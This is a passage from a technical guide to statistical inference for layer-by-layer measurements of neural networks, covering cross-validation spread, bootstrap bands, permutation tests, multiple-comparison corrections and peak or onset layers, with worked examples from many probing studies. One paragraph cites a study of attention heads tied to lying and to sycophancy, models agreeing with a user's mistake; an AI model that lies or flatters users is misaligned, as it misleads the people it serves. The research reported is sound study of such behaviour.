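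With only 565 cases, Kavuri and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the cases into five parts, or folds, and tested on each fold in turn after training on the other four. Their curves show the mean over the five folds, with one standard deviation shaded on either side. The standard deviation reaches 0.09, which they attribute to test sets with about three cases per class. They decline to interpret differences of a few hundredths between the peaks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, also reports its probe scores as a mean and standard deviation over five folds.

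The spread over folds measures how much the score on one fifth of the data varies. It is not the standard error of the plotted curve, which averages the scores from all five folds. For an ordinary accuracy of 43%, chance variation on one fold of 113 cases has a standard deviation of 0.047, but the average over all 565 cases has a standard error of about 0.021. If Kavuri and colleagues had used ten folds, the spread would have grown to about 0.066, but the standard error would have stayed roughly the same.

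Dividing the spread by √5 gives a rough standard error, but the formula assumes independent folds. Their training sets overlap, as the EEG decoders' did, and each fold's test cases are training cases for the other four. The spread therefore tends to understate how much the result would change with entirely new training data. Cai and colleagues note that one published formula for the variance of cross-validated scores is valid only if variation from training is small compared with variation from testing. That condition is doubtful for a probe that has to learn 23 classes from about 450 examples.

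The shading is not a confidence interval either, because its coverage depends on the number of folds. If the folds were independent and their scores normal, the mean ± one standard deviation would cover the true value in about 91% of studies with five folds and 99% with ten, so it would be wrong to read the shading as a 68% or 95% interval in either case.

The shading is still enough to judge the largest features of the curves. In Llama 3.1 8B, macro-F1 rises from near chance to at least 0.28 by layer 9, an increase several times the largest fold spread. It gains at most another 0.06 by its peak at layer 32, and readers can't tell from the shading whether this later rise is real. Both layers are tested on the same cases, so the paired difference could be far more precise than the shading suggests.

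The same applies to the small differences between peaks. Kavuri and colleagues also trained probes on the question alone, without the wrong answer. In Gemma-2-2B both versions score highest at layer 26, with accuracies of 43.5% and 40.3%. Treating the two as independent gives a standard error of about 0.029 for the difference of 0.032, which is unremarkable. If the two versions' results correlate at 0.7 across cases, the standard error is 0.016 and the difference is two standard errors. At 0.9 it would be more than three. Kavuri and colleagues were right not to read such gaps from the shading, but the stored predictions might have allowed them to say more. (These figures treat the 565 cases as independent and ignore the selection of the peak, so the real evidence is weaker.)

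A whole-curve bootstrap of this study could start from the predictions each case received when its fold was the test set. The 565 cases come from 391 questions on 188 topics, and Kavuri and colleagues kept each topic within one fold, so topics are a natural unit to resample. This grouping also prevents duplicates from appearing in both the training and test data, since all cases from one question have identical activations in the version without the wrong answer. A misconception that occurs in only three topics would be missing from about 5% of the bootstrap samples, so the analyst has to decide beforehand how to score a missing class in macro-F1 and apply the same rule at every layer.

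### Redrawing whole families: the chart-reading study

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, studied how two models that accept both images and text read the height of a bar in a chart. Their profiles come from activation patching. They showed a model one chart, replaced some of its activations at one layer with those from another chart, and measured how far the model's preference moved from the first chart's answer to the intended new answer, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). This method doesn't use a probe, so there is nothing to refit.

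In one experiment, the charts come in families of four that combine two bar heights with two vertical-axis scales. Niu and colleagues inserted activations for both a new height and a new scale, taking them from separate charts in the "joint-cross" condition and from a single chart with both changes in the "joint-coherent" condition. For the profiles, they resampled whole families 500 times from a set of 500 and plotted pointwise 95% bands. The family is the natural unit to resample because its charts have the same layout, colours and labels.

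Redrawing families also keeps the two conditions paired, although Niu and colleagues plot a separate band for each. Where the image activations enter the language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 0.803 (interval 0.795 to 0.811) in the joint-cross condition and 0.867 (0.860 to 0.873) in the joint-coherent condition. This gap is about 12 standard errors even if the two estimates are treated as independent. If the bands at the 28 layers are similarly narrow, gaps of this size would still be clear after widening the bands by a factor of 1.6.

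The bands support a claim about a layer chosen in advance, for example that joint-cross patching at layer 10 has an effect within a certain range. Claiming that the joint-cross curve is lower at every layer from 5 to 15 would require a simultaneous band for the paired difference. Where the curves are close, the separate bands don't show which is higher. With 500 draws, the limits are also slightly unstable because each depends on the 12 or 13 most extreme curves on its side. Repeating the bootstrap would typically move a limit by about 0.12 standard errors, compared with 0.04 for 5,000 draws.

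These bands apply only to charts that the models can read. Of 10,000 generated families, Niu and colleagues kept the 4,903 for which both models answered all four charts correctly, and chose 500 of those. Resampling these 500 simulates drawing a new sample of equally easy families.

In other experiments, Niu and colleagues resampled individual questions, though some came from the same chart. They checked how this affected a comparison between patching the changed top of a bar and patching its unchanged body. In Qwen, patching the top restored 0.455 more of the original preference than patching the body. The interval for this difference, paired by question, was 0.430 to 0.478 when they resampled questions and 0.431 to 0.478 when they resampled whole charts. The close match is unsurprising, since the 500 questions came from 417 charts.

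They claim that the effect of patching the chart's legend fades earlier than that of patching the bar. This claim is about the whole curve, and they tested it without a band. For each question, they divided the curve by its value at the first layer and computed the area under the result, which is larger when the effect lasts longer. They then resampled the paired differences in area between the two kinds of patch. The average difference was 0.169 for Qwen and 0.259 for the other model, InternVL3.5-8B, and both intervals exclude zero. Because each question contributes a single number, the test needs no correction for the number of layers and already accounts for the correlation between them.

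## Testing against chance: permuting labels, seeds and concepts

A bootstrap band shows how far a profile might move if the researcher repeated the study. To judge whether a result could be luck, the researcher also needs to know what the profile would look like if there were nothing to find. For a yes-or-no probe on balanced data, chance is 50% at any one layer, but the highest accuracy across 32 layers will usually exceed 50% even if no layer contains any information about the label. Other measures have no obvious chance level. A permutation test estimates the chance level from the data. The researcher rearranges the data in ways that would make no difference under the null hypothesis, recomputes the result each time, and counts how often it is at least as strong as the result from the real data.

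### Matching the exchange to the null hypothesis

A permutation test is valid only if the items it rearranges are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis their joint distribution is the same in any order. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that this condition is weaker than independence. Exchangeable observations can be correlated, as long as every pair is correlated to the same degree.

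Layers are not exchangeable. Layers 14 and 15 are more alike than layers 14 and 30, so shuffling the layers makes a profile far more jagged than a real one, whether or not the null hypothesis is true. Sliding the whole curve along the depth axis keeps most neighbours together, but requires further assumptions. The analyst has to permute something else, such as labels, seeds or concepts, depending on the null hypothesis.

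| Null hypothesis | What to exchange |
|---|---|
| No layer contains information about the property | The items' labels, within clusters or between whole clusters |
| Two methods perform alike on the same seeds | The names of the two methods, separately within each seed |
| Two separately trained groups of models perform alike | The group names, across all the models |
| The average difference between two conditions is zero | The sign of the whole difference curve of each seed, concept or subject |

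When examples come in clusters, the clusters limit how labels can be shuffled. Suppose that 500 sentences come from 50 templates, ten from each. If every template has both positive and negative versions, the analyst shuffles labels within each template. If all ten sentences from a template have the same label, the analyst shuffles labels between whole templates. In the second case, if the probe's successes correlate at 0.5 within a template, shuffling all 500 labels freely would understate the spread of chance accuracies by a factor of 2.3, and a useless probe would pass a one-sided 5% test about 24% of the time.

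Swapping the labels of two methods within a seed flips the sign of that seed's difference curve. If the null hypothesis is that the methods are interchangeable, each difference curve is as likely as its negative. If it is only that the average difference is zero, the analyst must also assume that the differences are symmetric around zero. A method that usually gains a little and occasionally fails badly violates that assumption.

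*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses a restricted exchange to compare the attention heads (parallel components within a layer) that matter most for lying with those that matter most for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistake. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same for both. Some of this overlap could arise because both tasks rely on the same few layers, so the test shuffles heads only within their own layer. In all eight models tested, the real overlap was still larger than in any of 10,000 shuffles.

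### From rearrangements to a p-value

Suppose that the analyst makes B random rearrangements and that b of them score at least as high as the real data. The p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The added ones count the real arrangement, which under the null hypothesis is one of B + 1 equally likely arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if all the rearrangements are different and none reproduces the original. If repeats are allowed, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large. When few rearrangements are possible, the analyst can score all of them, including the original, and report the share that score at least as high as the real data.

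Many analysts use b/B instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives, especially in studies that run many tests. In its example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each gives about 30 p-values of exactly zero when no gene has an effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. Layer profiles have the same problem on a smaller scale. With 32 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. With 100 permutations, b/B falls below this only when b = 0, which happens at 1 in 101 uninformative layers, about six times the intended rate.

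The number of permutations also sets the smallest possible p-value. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), probes on five text-embedding models all beat each of 200 label shuffles, so all five have the same p-value, 1/201 ≈ 0.005. If a researcher ran this test at each of 32 layers, the Bonferroni correction would raise the smallest possible p-value to 0.16. The researcher would need at least 639 permutations for any layer to be significant at the 0.05 level.

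If the labels affected how the researcher fitted or selected the probe, the safest approach is to repeat those steps for each permutation. This takes little compute for a linear probe fitted by least squares. Its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the researcher can compute the matrix once and multiply it by each set of permuted labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, states that 1,000 permutations across 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. The shortcut does not apply to logistic regression, which many probing studies use.

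### One permutation for every layer

Each permutation has to be the same at every layer. If sentence 17 receives the label of sentence 203 at layer 14, it must receive that label at layer 15 as well. This preserves the correlation between layers, as drawing whole rows does in the bootstrap.

Shuffling separately at each layer can make a test either too lenient or too strict. If 26 uninformative layers have errors that all correlate at 0.9, separate shuffles produce a null distribution for their average accuracy that is nearly five times too narrow, so the average is significant at the 5% level in more than a third of studies. For the best layer, separate shuffles make the significance threshold too high, because the highest of 26 independent values tends to be larger than the highest of 26 correlated ones. The test then misses real effects.

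Shared permutations can also be used to test a run of layers above chance. If a probe scores above 50% at 20 layers in a row, the analyst can count how many of the permuted profiles have a run at least that long. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how dependent the layers are, because the permuted profiles already reflect that dependence.

### Correcting for a search over layers

A researcher who tests every layer and reports the best one has made 32 attempts at a significant result. The maximum statistic corrects for this as follows:

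1. Permute the labels once and recompute the whole profile.
2. Record its highest value over all layers.
3. Repeat B times to obtain a list of B maxima.
4. Compare each layer of the real profile with this list, using the p-value formula above.

The correction works because there is a false positive somewhere if and only if the maximum exceeds the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain scans. A threshold that only 5% of the maxima exceed therefore limits the probability of even one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, to 5%. The researcher can report every layer above the threshold, not just the best one.

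For 500 balanced test items and 32 layers whose errors correlate at 0.9, the thresholds are roughly as follows.

| Method | Accuracy a layer must exceed | Chance of any false positive |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.7% | 15% |
| Maximum statistic | 55.0% | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 56.6% | below 5% |

Without correlation, the uncorrected test would have an 81% chance of a false positive, and the maximum statistic would do no better than Bonferroni.

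If some layers are noisier than others, their chance values dominate the maxima and raise the significance threshold for the quieter layers. To avoid this, the analyst can divide each layer's distance from chance by its standard deviation over the permutations, or use a t-statistic, before taking the maximum. Winkler and colleagues recommend statistics whose null distribution is the same everywhere.

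Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported layers. The usual Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the p-values of the L layers from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/L, and reports the first k layers. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses it for tests across layers, with each seed as one observation. Each layer's threshold depends on the other layers' p-values. If 20 of 32 layers carry a strong signal, the next layer needs only p ≤ 0.033, compared with 0.0016 under Bonferroni. The method is reasonable for choosing layers to investigate further, but it gives weak support for a claim about any particular layer, such as the earliest one reported.

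Neuroimaging researchers also use cluster-based tests. Adapted to layers, such a test marks every layer whose t-statistic exceeds a preset value, adds up the t-statistics within each unbroken run of marked layers, and compares the largest sum with the largest sum from each permuted profile. It can detect a weak effect that extends over many layers, none of which would pass alone. A significant result applies to the whole run, so it doesn't show that the signal is present at any particular layer, including the first. The advantage over the maximum statistic may be small for layer profiles, because strong correlation between layers also produces long runs by chance.

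### A search over pairs of layers

The search is larger when researchers compare two models, since they can match any layer of one with any layer of the other. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied how this larger search affects a well-known claim that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. The original evidence for it came from running images through a vision model and their captions through a language model, scoring the similarity of every pair of layers, and keeping the highest score.

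Gröger and colleagues shuffle which image belongs to which caption, apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recompute the scores for all layer pairs and record the maximum. They take τ, the value that 5% of these maxima exceed, and convert the real maximum T into a calibrated score,

(T − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if T is below τ. A score of zero means that the match is within the range of chance, and 1 means that it is perfect.

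They first tried this on artificial models made of random numbers, with 2 to 128 layers. The highest raw similarity rose with the number of layers even though the models had nothing in common. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove this increase, but calibrating the maximum itself did. The inflation should be smaller in real models, because their neighbouring layers are similar, while the layers of these artificial models were independent.

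They then reanalysed 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. One measure, linear CKA, compares the overall geometry of the two sets of activations. Calibration reduced its correlation with the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Part of the difference arises because the chance level of CKA rises with layer width, and larger models tend to be wider as well as deeper. For shared neighbours, the chance level at any one layer pair is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width.

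Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The case for shared neighbours is strong, but the case against convergence in overall geometry is less clear, because the correlation of 0.45 is still positive and the 204 combinations reuse a much smaller number of models. Judging whether a trend remains would require resampling the models.

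### How few units limit the p-value

With n seeds, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign signs to their difference curves, and the real assignment is one of them. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/2ⁿ. The smallest two-sided p-value is twice as large, because reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result.

| Seeds, concepts or subjects | Sign assignments | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
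|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

With five seeds, a two-sided test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large and consistent the effect. A one-sided test can, but only if the researcher chose the direction in advance.

With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value for a layer is 1/32, or about 0.031. Bonferroni correction across 32 layers raises this to 1, so no layer can pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method can select a layer only if at least 20 of the 32 layers reach the minimum of 0.031. The maximum statistic can still give a corrected p-value of 0.031, because the analyst flips each seed's whole curve at once and so there are still only 32 assignments. To reach that value, the highest t-statistic in the real data must exceed the highest one in each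 of the other 31 assignments.

Comparing two separately trained groups of models allows more rearrangements than comparing matched pairs, but it loses the precision of pairing. Ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.004. With three models in each group, there are only 20 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

A sign-flip test across seeds accounts only for variation between seeds. If all five seeds share the same test items, a p-value of 0.031 supports a claim about new seeds on those items, not about new items.

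### Flipping items, pairs of groups and listeners

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, shows how much the choice of unit can change a result. Robbani asked Mistral-7B to predict how members of different demographic groups would answer survey questions. Robbani replaced the activations for one group's identity with those for another group, one layer at a time, and measured whether the prediction moved towards the second group's real answers. For each of six types of identity, such as race combined with political ideology, Robbani tested 12 pairs of groups on 20 questions each, or 240 items, at all 32 layers.

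The significance test flips the sign of an item's effect at all layers at once and records the highest t-statistic over the layers. For race and ideology, the highest value was 4.55, at layer 11, with a corrected p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 permutations. Four of the six types were significant at the 5% level. But the 20 questions for each pair of groups share the same two identities, so they are not independent. Robbani therefore averaged the effects within each pair and tested all 4,096 ways of flipping the signs of the 12 averages. The highest t-statistic for race and ideology fell to 3.22, its p-value rose to 0.066, and none of the six types remained significant.

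Robbani had also chosen layer 11 in advance, based on a separate analysis of how the model represents the groups. Without a search over layers, the p-value there is 0.0020, which passes a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests at preselected layers. The maximum statistic, which accounts for the search, gives a doubtful 0.066. Multiplying 0.0020 by the 32 layers gives almost the same value, 0.064, so correlation between layers did not make the correction smaller in this scan.

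In a study of people, the natural units are the people. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined whether deeper layers of language models correspond to later stages of language processing in the brain. They used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince*. For each layer, they predicted the activity of 416 brain regions from its activations and computed a brain score, the correlation between predicted and actual activity in a part of the recording not used for fitting.

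To compare two layers in one region, Yang and colleagues calculated the difference in brain score for each listener, randomly flipped the signs of these differences and recomputed the average. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method across the 416 regions, separately for each pair of layers. In the 12-layer GPT-2, five of the 66 pairs differed significantly, each in one region. In the 32-layer Mistral model, about a quarter of the 496 pairs differed significantly in at least one region. Layers 1 and 14 differed in 58 regions, the most of any pair.

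Because they corrected each pair of layers separately, up to 5% of pairs would have at least one significant region by chance even if no layers differed. That is about three pairs for GPT-2, close to the five they found, and about 25 for Mistral, where they found 122. The Mistral result is hard to explain by chance, although errors in pairs that share a layer tend to be correlated. The many comparisons that found no difference are weaker evidence that layers predict the brain equally well. Brain scores were very low, averaging 0.014 at the last layer of the main model for English, so small differences between layers would be hard to detect in any one region.

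In one of their checks, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of modelling the delay between hearing a word and the change in blood flow that the scanner detects. Averaged over regions, brain scores were 0.0066 higher with one method than with the other. A test that flipped the signs of listeners' differences gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0021. A regression on all listeners and regions together, which treated regions as separate evidence, gave about 10⁻⁹¹. The regression allowed listeners to differ in their overall score but not in how much they benefited from the better method. Its standard error was about one seventh of the one calculated from the differences between listeners.

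### Random networks as a baseline

If a probe outperforms every probe trained on shuffled labels, the activations contain information about the label, but that information may already have been in the input. The words of a film review reveal much of its sentiment, and a network with random weights often preserves enough information about those words for a probe to predict the sentiment. A probe on an untrained network can therefore pass a label-permutation test, and this is not a false positive, because the activations do contain the information. Researchers have to compare the trained network with untrained ones to find out whether training contributed anything.

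*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes such a test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The researcher gives the network new random weights B times and trains the same probes on each version. The p-value formula is the same, but b is now the number of random networks whose probes score at least as high as the trained network's. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 ≈ 0.01.

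The study applies this test to three tasks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on the 12-layer BERT classified 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over them did grow in the later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes on BERT labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
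- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained starting vectors for each token and randomised only the layers. These vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

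This test could not detect a contribution from BERT's training in the sentiment task, but training may still have contributed. The 25 standard deviations in the geography task could reflect a small contribution, since they are measured against the spread between random networks. That spread is small because all the random networks share the same starting vectors and place names. The gain in explained variance is a better guide to the size of the effect.

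The choice of what to randomise also changes the null hypothesis. Randomising all the weights, as in the BERT tasks, tests whether training as a whole made the property easier to read. Keeping the trained starting vectors and randomising the rest, as in the geography task, tests whether the layers added anything to those vectors. Both designs give a score for every layer of each random network, so the researcher can standardise the layers and use the maximum statistic to correct for searching over depth. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would instead need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

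Permuting labels is enough for a team that wants a detector for harmful requests, because the team only needs to know that the signal is readable. To support the claim that a model computes a property in its middle layers, the profile also has to rise above those of random networks given the same input.

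## Reporting a peak layer or an onset layer

Many papers reduce a layer profile to a single layer, either the peak layer, where the profile is highest, or the onset layer, where a signal first counts as present under some rule. A permutation test can show that a signal exists somewhere in the network, but the claim that it peaks or begins at a particular layer is separate and usually less well supported. Researchers find both kinds of layer by searching the profile, so noise affects which layer they report as well as the accuracy they report for it.

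### Why the highest value is too high

Suppose the probes at all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests them on the same 500 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.018. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 measured accuracies is on average 2.07 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the researcher would typically report a peak of 83.7%. If the errors correlate at 0.9 between every pair of layers, most of the noise raises or lowers the whole curve and doesn't affect which layer is highest. The remaining noise biases the peak upward by 2.07 × 0.018 × √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.012, so the typical peak is 81.2%.

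The bias is largest when the true curve is flat, because any layer could then have the highest measured accuracy. If one layer is truly better than all others by several standard errors of the paired difference, it will be the measured peak in almost every repetition, so its measured accuracy is nearly unbiased.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured this bias on real activations. Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model was about to answer a factual question correctly. The score was the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the accuracy of a classifier that saw only the question. When Kazei permuted the labels, this margin averaged 0.6 percentage points instead of zero, and in 5% of permutations it exceeded 1.3 points. Kazei therefore warns against reading anything into margins of about one point, such as the 0.94 points for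 Llama 3.2 3B on one set of questions. (The permutations used only one of the study's four question-only classifiers, so the comparison is approximate.)

Resampling would not have exposed the problem. In 30 random subsamples of the questions, the Llama margin ranged from 0.21 to 1.88 points. But Kazei searched for the best layer in every subsample, so all 30 margins have the same upward bias.

The position of a peak can be even less certain than its height. The sentiment curve in *Steering Without Breaking* peaks at layer 8, but only 0.3 points above layers 9 and 11. If the results at two layers correlate at 0.9 across items, a 0.3-point gap needs about 12,000 test items to reach two standard errors. If the true curve is flat and the errors drift smoothly with depth, the measured peak is most likely to fall at the first or last layer, because a middle layer has to score higher than the layers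 on both sides.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

The simplest way to remove the bias in a peak's height is to choose the layer on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on another. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAPTOR*, which compares methods of training probes on six language models and six yes-or-no concepts, such as sarcasm and hate speech. For each of five seeds, they split the data into roughly 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained probes at every layer, picked the layer with the highest validation accuracy and reported that layer's accuracy on the test items. Because the test items played no part in the choice, choosing the best layer could not bias its test accuracy upward.

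Each of the five seeds can pick a different layer, so the average over seeds measures the accuracy of choosing a layer on validation data and then using it. Someone who wants one good layer for steering needs that average, but it doesn't show where the peak is. On a flat curve, the chosen layer could change with every seed while the test accuracy barely changed, so a researcher making a claim about depth should also list the chosen layers.

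Gao and colleagues report both the best-layer accuracy and the average accuracy over all layers, and the ranking of methods can depend on which measure is used. Across the 36 combinations of model and concept, their own probe, a logistic regression with a tuned penalty, averages 86.64% at the chosen layer, compared with 86.37% for a nonlinear probe called xRFM. Averaged over all layers, xRFM is ahead, at 81.88% to 81.85%. Both gaps are small, but reporting only one measure would hide the change in ranking.

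If a dataset is too small for a separate validation set, the analyst can choose the best layer on the items in each bootstrap draw, score it on the items left out of that draw, and average the scores. Tsamardinos and colleagues use this method to correct for choosing between versions of a model.

### Listing the layers that could be the peak

To describe the position of a peak, the analyst can report every layer that the data do not rule out as the best. The test for a given layer ℓ uses the stored curves from a whole-curve bootstrap:

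1. For every other layer k, take its lead over ℓ, which is â(k) − â(ℓ), and divide it by the bootstrap standard error of that difference. Record the largest result over all k.
2. Repeat this for each bootstrap draw, but subtract the measured lead from the lead in the draw before dividing.
3. Drop ℓ if the value from step 1 exceeds 95% of the values from step 2. Otherwise keep it.

The remaining layers include the truly best one in about 95% of repetitions of the study. Testing all 32 layers needs no further correction, because the list can omit the best layer only if that layer fails its own test. With 500 items, an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the list contains every layer whose accuracy is within about 2.2 percentage points of the highest.

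Kazei reports a simpler version, which includes every layer whose score is within one standard deviation of the peak score, as measured across five cross-validation folds. For predicting correct answers to 153 questions about obscure facts, the probe peaks at layer 7 with an accuracy of 0.805 ± 0.063, and the range runs from layer 1 to layer 28, the last. Kazei concludes that "layer 7" means nothing here. For detecting whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ended, the probe peaks at layer 13 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the range is layers 10 to 20.

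The spread over folds is not the standard error of a difference between layers, so these ranges can be too wide or too narrow. For the obscure questions, the paired test above would keep layers within about 0.04 of the peak if the correlation between layers is 0.9, and within 0.07 if it is 0.7. Kazei's cut-off of 0.063 is therefore reasonable, though partly by luck. For the questions about later events, the paired test would keep layers within 0.006 to 0.010 of the peak, so the cut-off of 0.005 may have excluded layers that are just as good.

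The analyst can also bootstrap the selection of the peak layer, recomputing the curve in each draw and recording which layer is highest. The share of draws in which each layer is highest is more informative than an interval, because the peaks may cluster at two distant layers with few in between.

Diera and Scherp used this approach for four relations between words, such as synonymy and antonymy, in three language models. The intervals for the peak layer were broad, and the order of the relations' peaks differed between models. They concluded that no single layer specialises in these relations. The true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. Their margins of error for accuracy are about what 600 independent test sentences per relation would give, but the sentences come from only 200 word pairs, each used in three templates. Accounting for this clustering could make the margins up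 to 1.7 times as wide.

The draws are less suitable for an interval around the peak's height. Each draw adds new noise to an already noisy curve, and the highest value is then picked again. On a flat curve, the redrawn peaks overstate the true accuracy by about 1.4 times as much as the measured peak does, so an interval made from their percentiles is too high.

### Summaries that cover all layers

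Some claims about depth don't require naming a single layer. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) studied how 13 language models represent questions such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she see him eat?". They trained probes to convert activations into distances between words that match the number of steps between those words in a standard grammatical diagram. The number of steps from "what" to "he" in the first question is the same as from "what" to "him" in the second, so a difference in probe distance reflects some structure that the diagram leaves out.

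Chen and Chin also tested questions of the form "What did she expect him to eat?". The two effects, each measured against the "see" questions, peaked at different layers in all 13 models. Chen and Chin call reporting only the peak "opportunistic". They report the share of layers at which the effect has the predicted sign and is significant after a false-discovery-rate correction. For the "think" questions, the median share across models is 94%, and the lowest is 63%, in Gemma-3-1B.

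The share of layers with a significant effect is harder to inflate by selection than a peak, but it depends on sample size. With enough sentences, even a tiny effect becomes significant at every layer. Gemma-3-1B also has the smallest typical effect, 0.10 compared with 0.50 in Gemma-3-27B, so the effect may be present at its other layers but too weak to detect with 1,000 sets of questions. Neighbouring layers also largely repeat each other, so each significant layer is not a separate confirmation of the effect.

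A later experiment did need a particular layer. Chen and Chin replaced the activations for the main verb with those from a question of another type and measured how the probe distances changed. They centred the measurement on the layer where the original effect was strongest, which they had chosen without looking at the replacement results. This avoids most of the selection bias, but they then reported the largest significant change among that layer and its two neighbours, which reintroduces a little.

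Diera and Scherp summarise each curve by its centre of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy:

CoM = Σ ℓ × a(ℓ) / Σ a(ℓ).

They divide the centre of mass by the index of the last layer, so that 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last. The result is near 0.5 for every relation in every model, and they conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers. But a flat accuracy curve also has a centre of mass of 0.5. If accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.90 over 26 layers, the centre of mass is 0.51. Even a jump from 0.50 to 0.90 halfway through the layers gives only 0.57, because the layers at chance still receive more than half the weight of the others.

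A reader who saw only a centre of mass of 0.51 would not guess that accuracy had risen by ten points, even though the estimate would be precise. With 500 items and a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the centre of mass of a flat curve would have a standard error of about 0.0004, so 0.51 would be about 25 standard errors from 0.50.

Subtracting chance accuracy from every layer before averaging makes the centre of mass more sensitive. For a yes-or-no probe, it is then 0.76 for the sudden jump but still only 0.53 for the steady rise. Subtracting the lowest accuracy on the curve raises the value for the steady rise to 0.68, but if the curve is nearly flat, this subtraction leaves little except noise. A centre of mass is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline and a plot of the curve.

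### What an onset depends on

A typical onset rule compares each layer with a threshold, such as the accuracy that only 5% of label permutations exceed. A weak signal crosses the threshold later than a strong one even if both start at the same layer. Suppose two properties are at chance up to layer 10, after which probe accuracy rises by 0.02 per layer for one and 0.01 per layer for the other. With a threshold of 0.05 above chance, their onsets are layers 13 and 16. Using four times as many test items lowers the threshold to about 0.025 above chance, which moves the onsets to layers 12 and 13 and narrows the gap between them from three layers to one.

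Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, apply an onset rule to individual test items. They gave 16 models short Python programs that each produce a single digit, and recorded two layers for every program. The answer becomes available at the first layer where a probe reads the correct digit. It becomes usable at the first layer where the probe is correct and the model can also produce the digit from that layer's activations without seeing the program. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer becomes usable on average 10.7 layers after it becomes available.

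Chen and colleagues resampled programs 10,000 times and found very narrow intervals around the average onsets, with half-widths between 0.002 and 0.005 of the model's depth, or roughly a tenth of a layer in a 28-layer model. They had 4,050 programs for each of six tasks, and pooling the 16 models gives about 65,000 results per task. Because they resampled programs, the intervals apply to new programs of the same kind run on the same models. The delay between available and usable answers ranges from 24% to 42% of depth across models. If the 16 values are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the average delay would be about ± 0.03, while they report ± 0.005 to ± 0.007. Even ± 0.03 may be too narrow, because many of the models belong to the same family.

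Narrow intervals also don't rule out a bias towards early layers. A probe can read the correct digit by luck, and the rule records the first layer where it succeeds, even if it fails at later ones. Average probe accuracy over the first 15% of layers is between 0.20 and 0.72, depending on the model and task. As a check, Chen and colleagues required two or three consecutive correct layers, and the average delay stayed at around ten layers. The stricter rule excludes isolated lucky guesses, but not a lucky guess that the probe repeats at several neighbouring layers.

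A different experiment gives better evidence that the later onset is real. The researchers moved activations from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then produced the correct digit. Depending on the task, the success rate averaged between 5% and 17% at layers before the answer counted as usable, and between 20% and 44% at the onset. A few layers later, the rate had risen further in all six tasks, whereas it would have fallen again if the onset reflected only lucky hits.

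### The protein-pocket study

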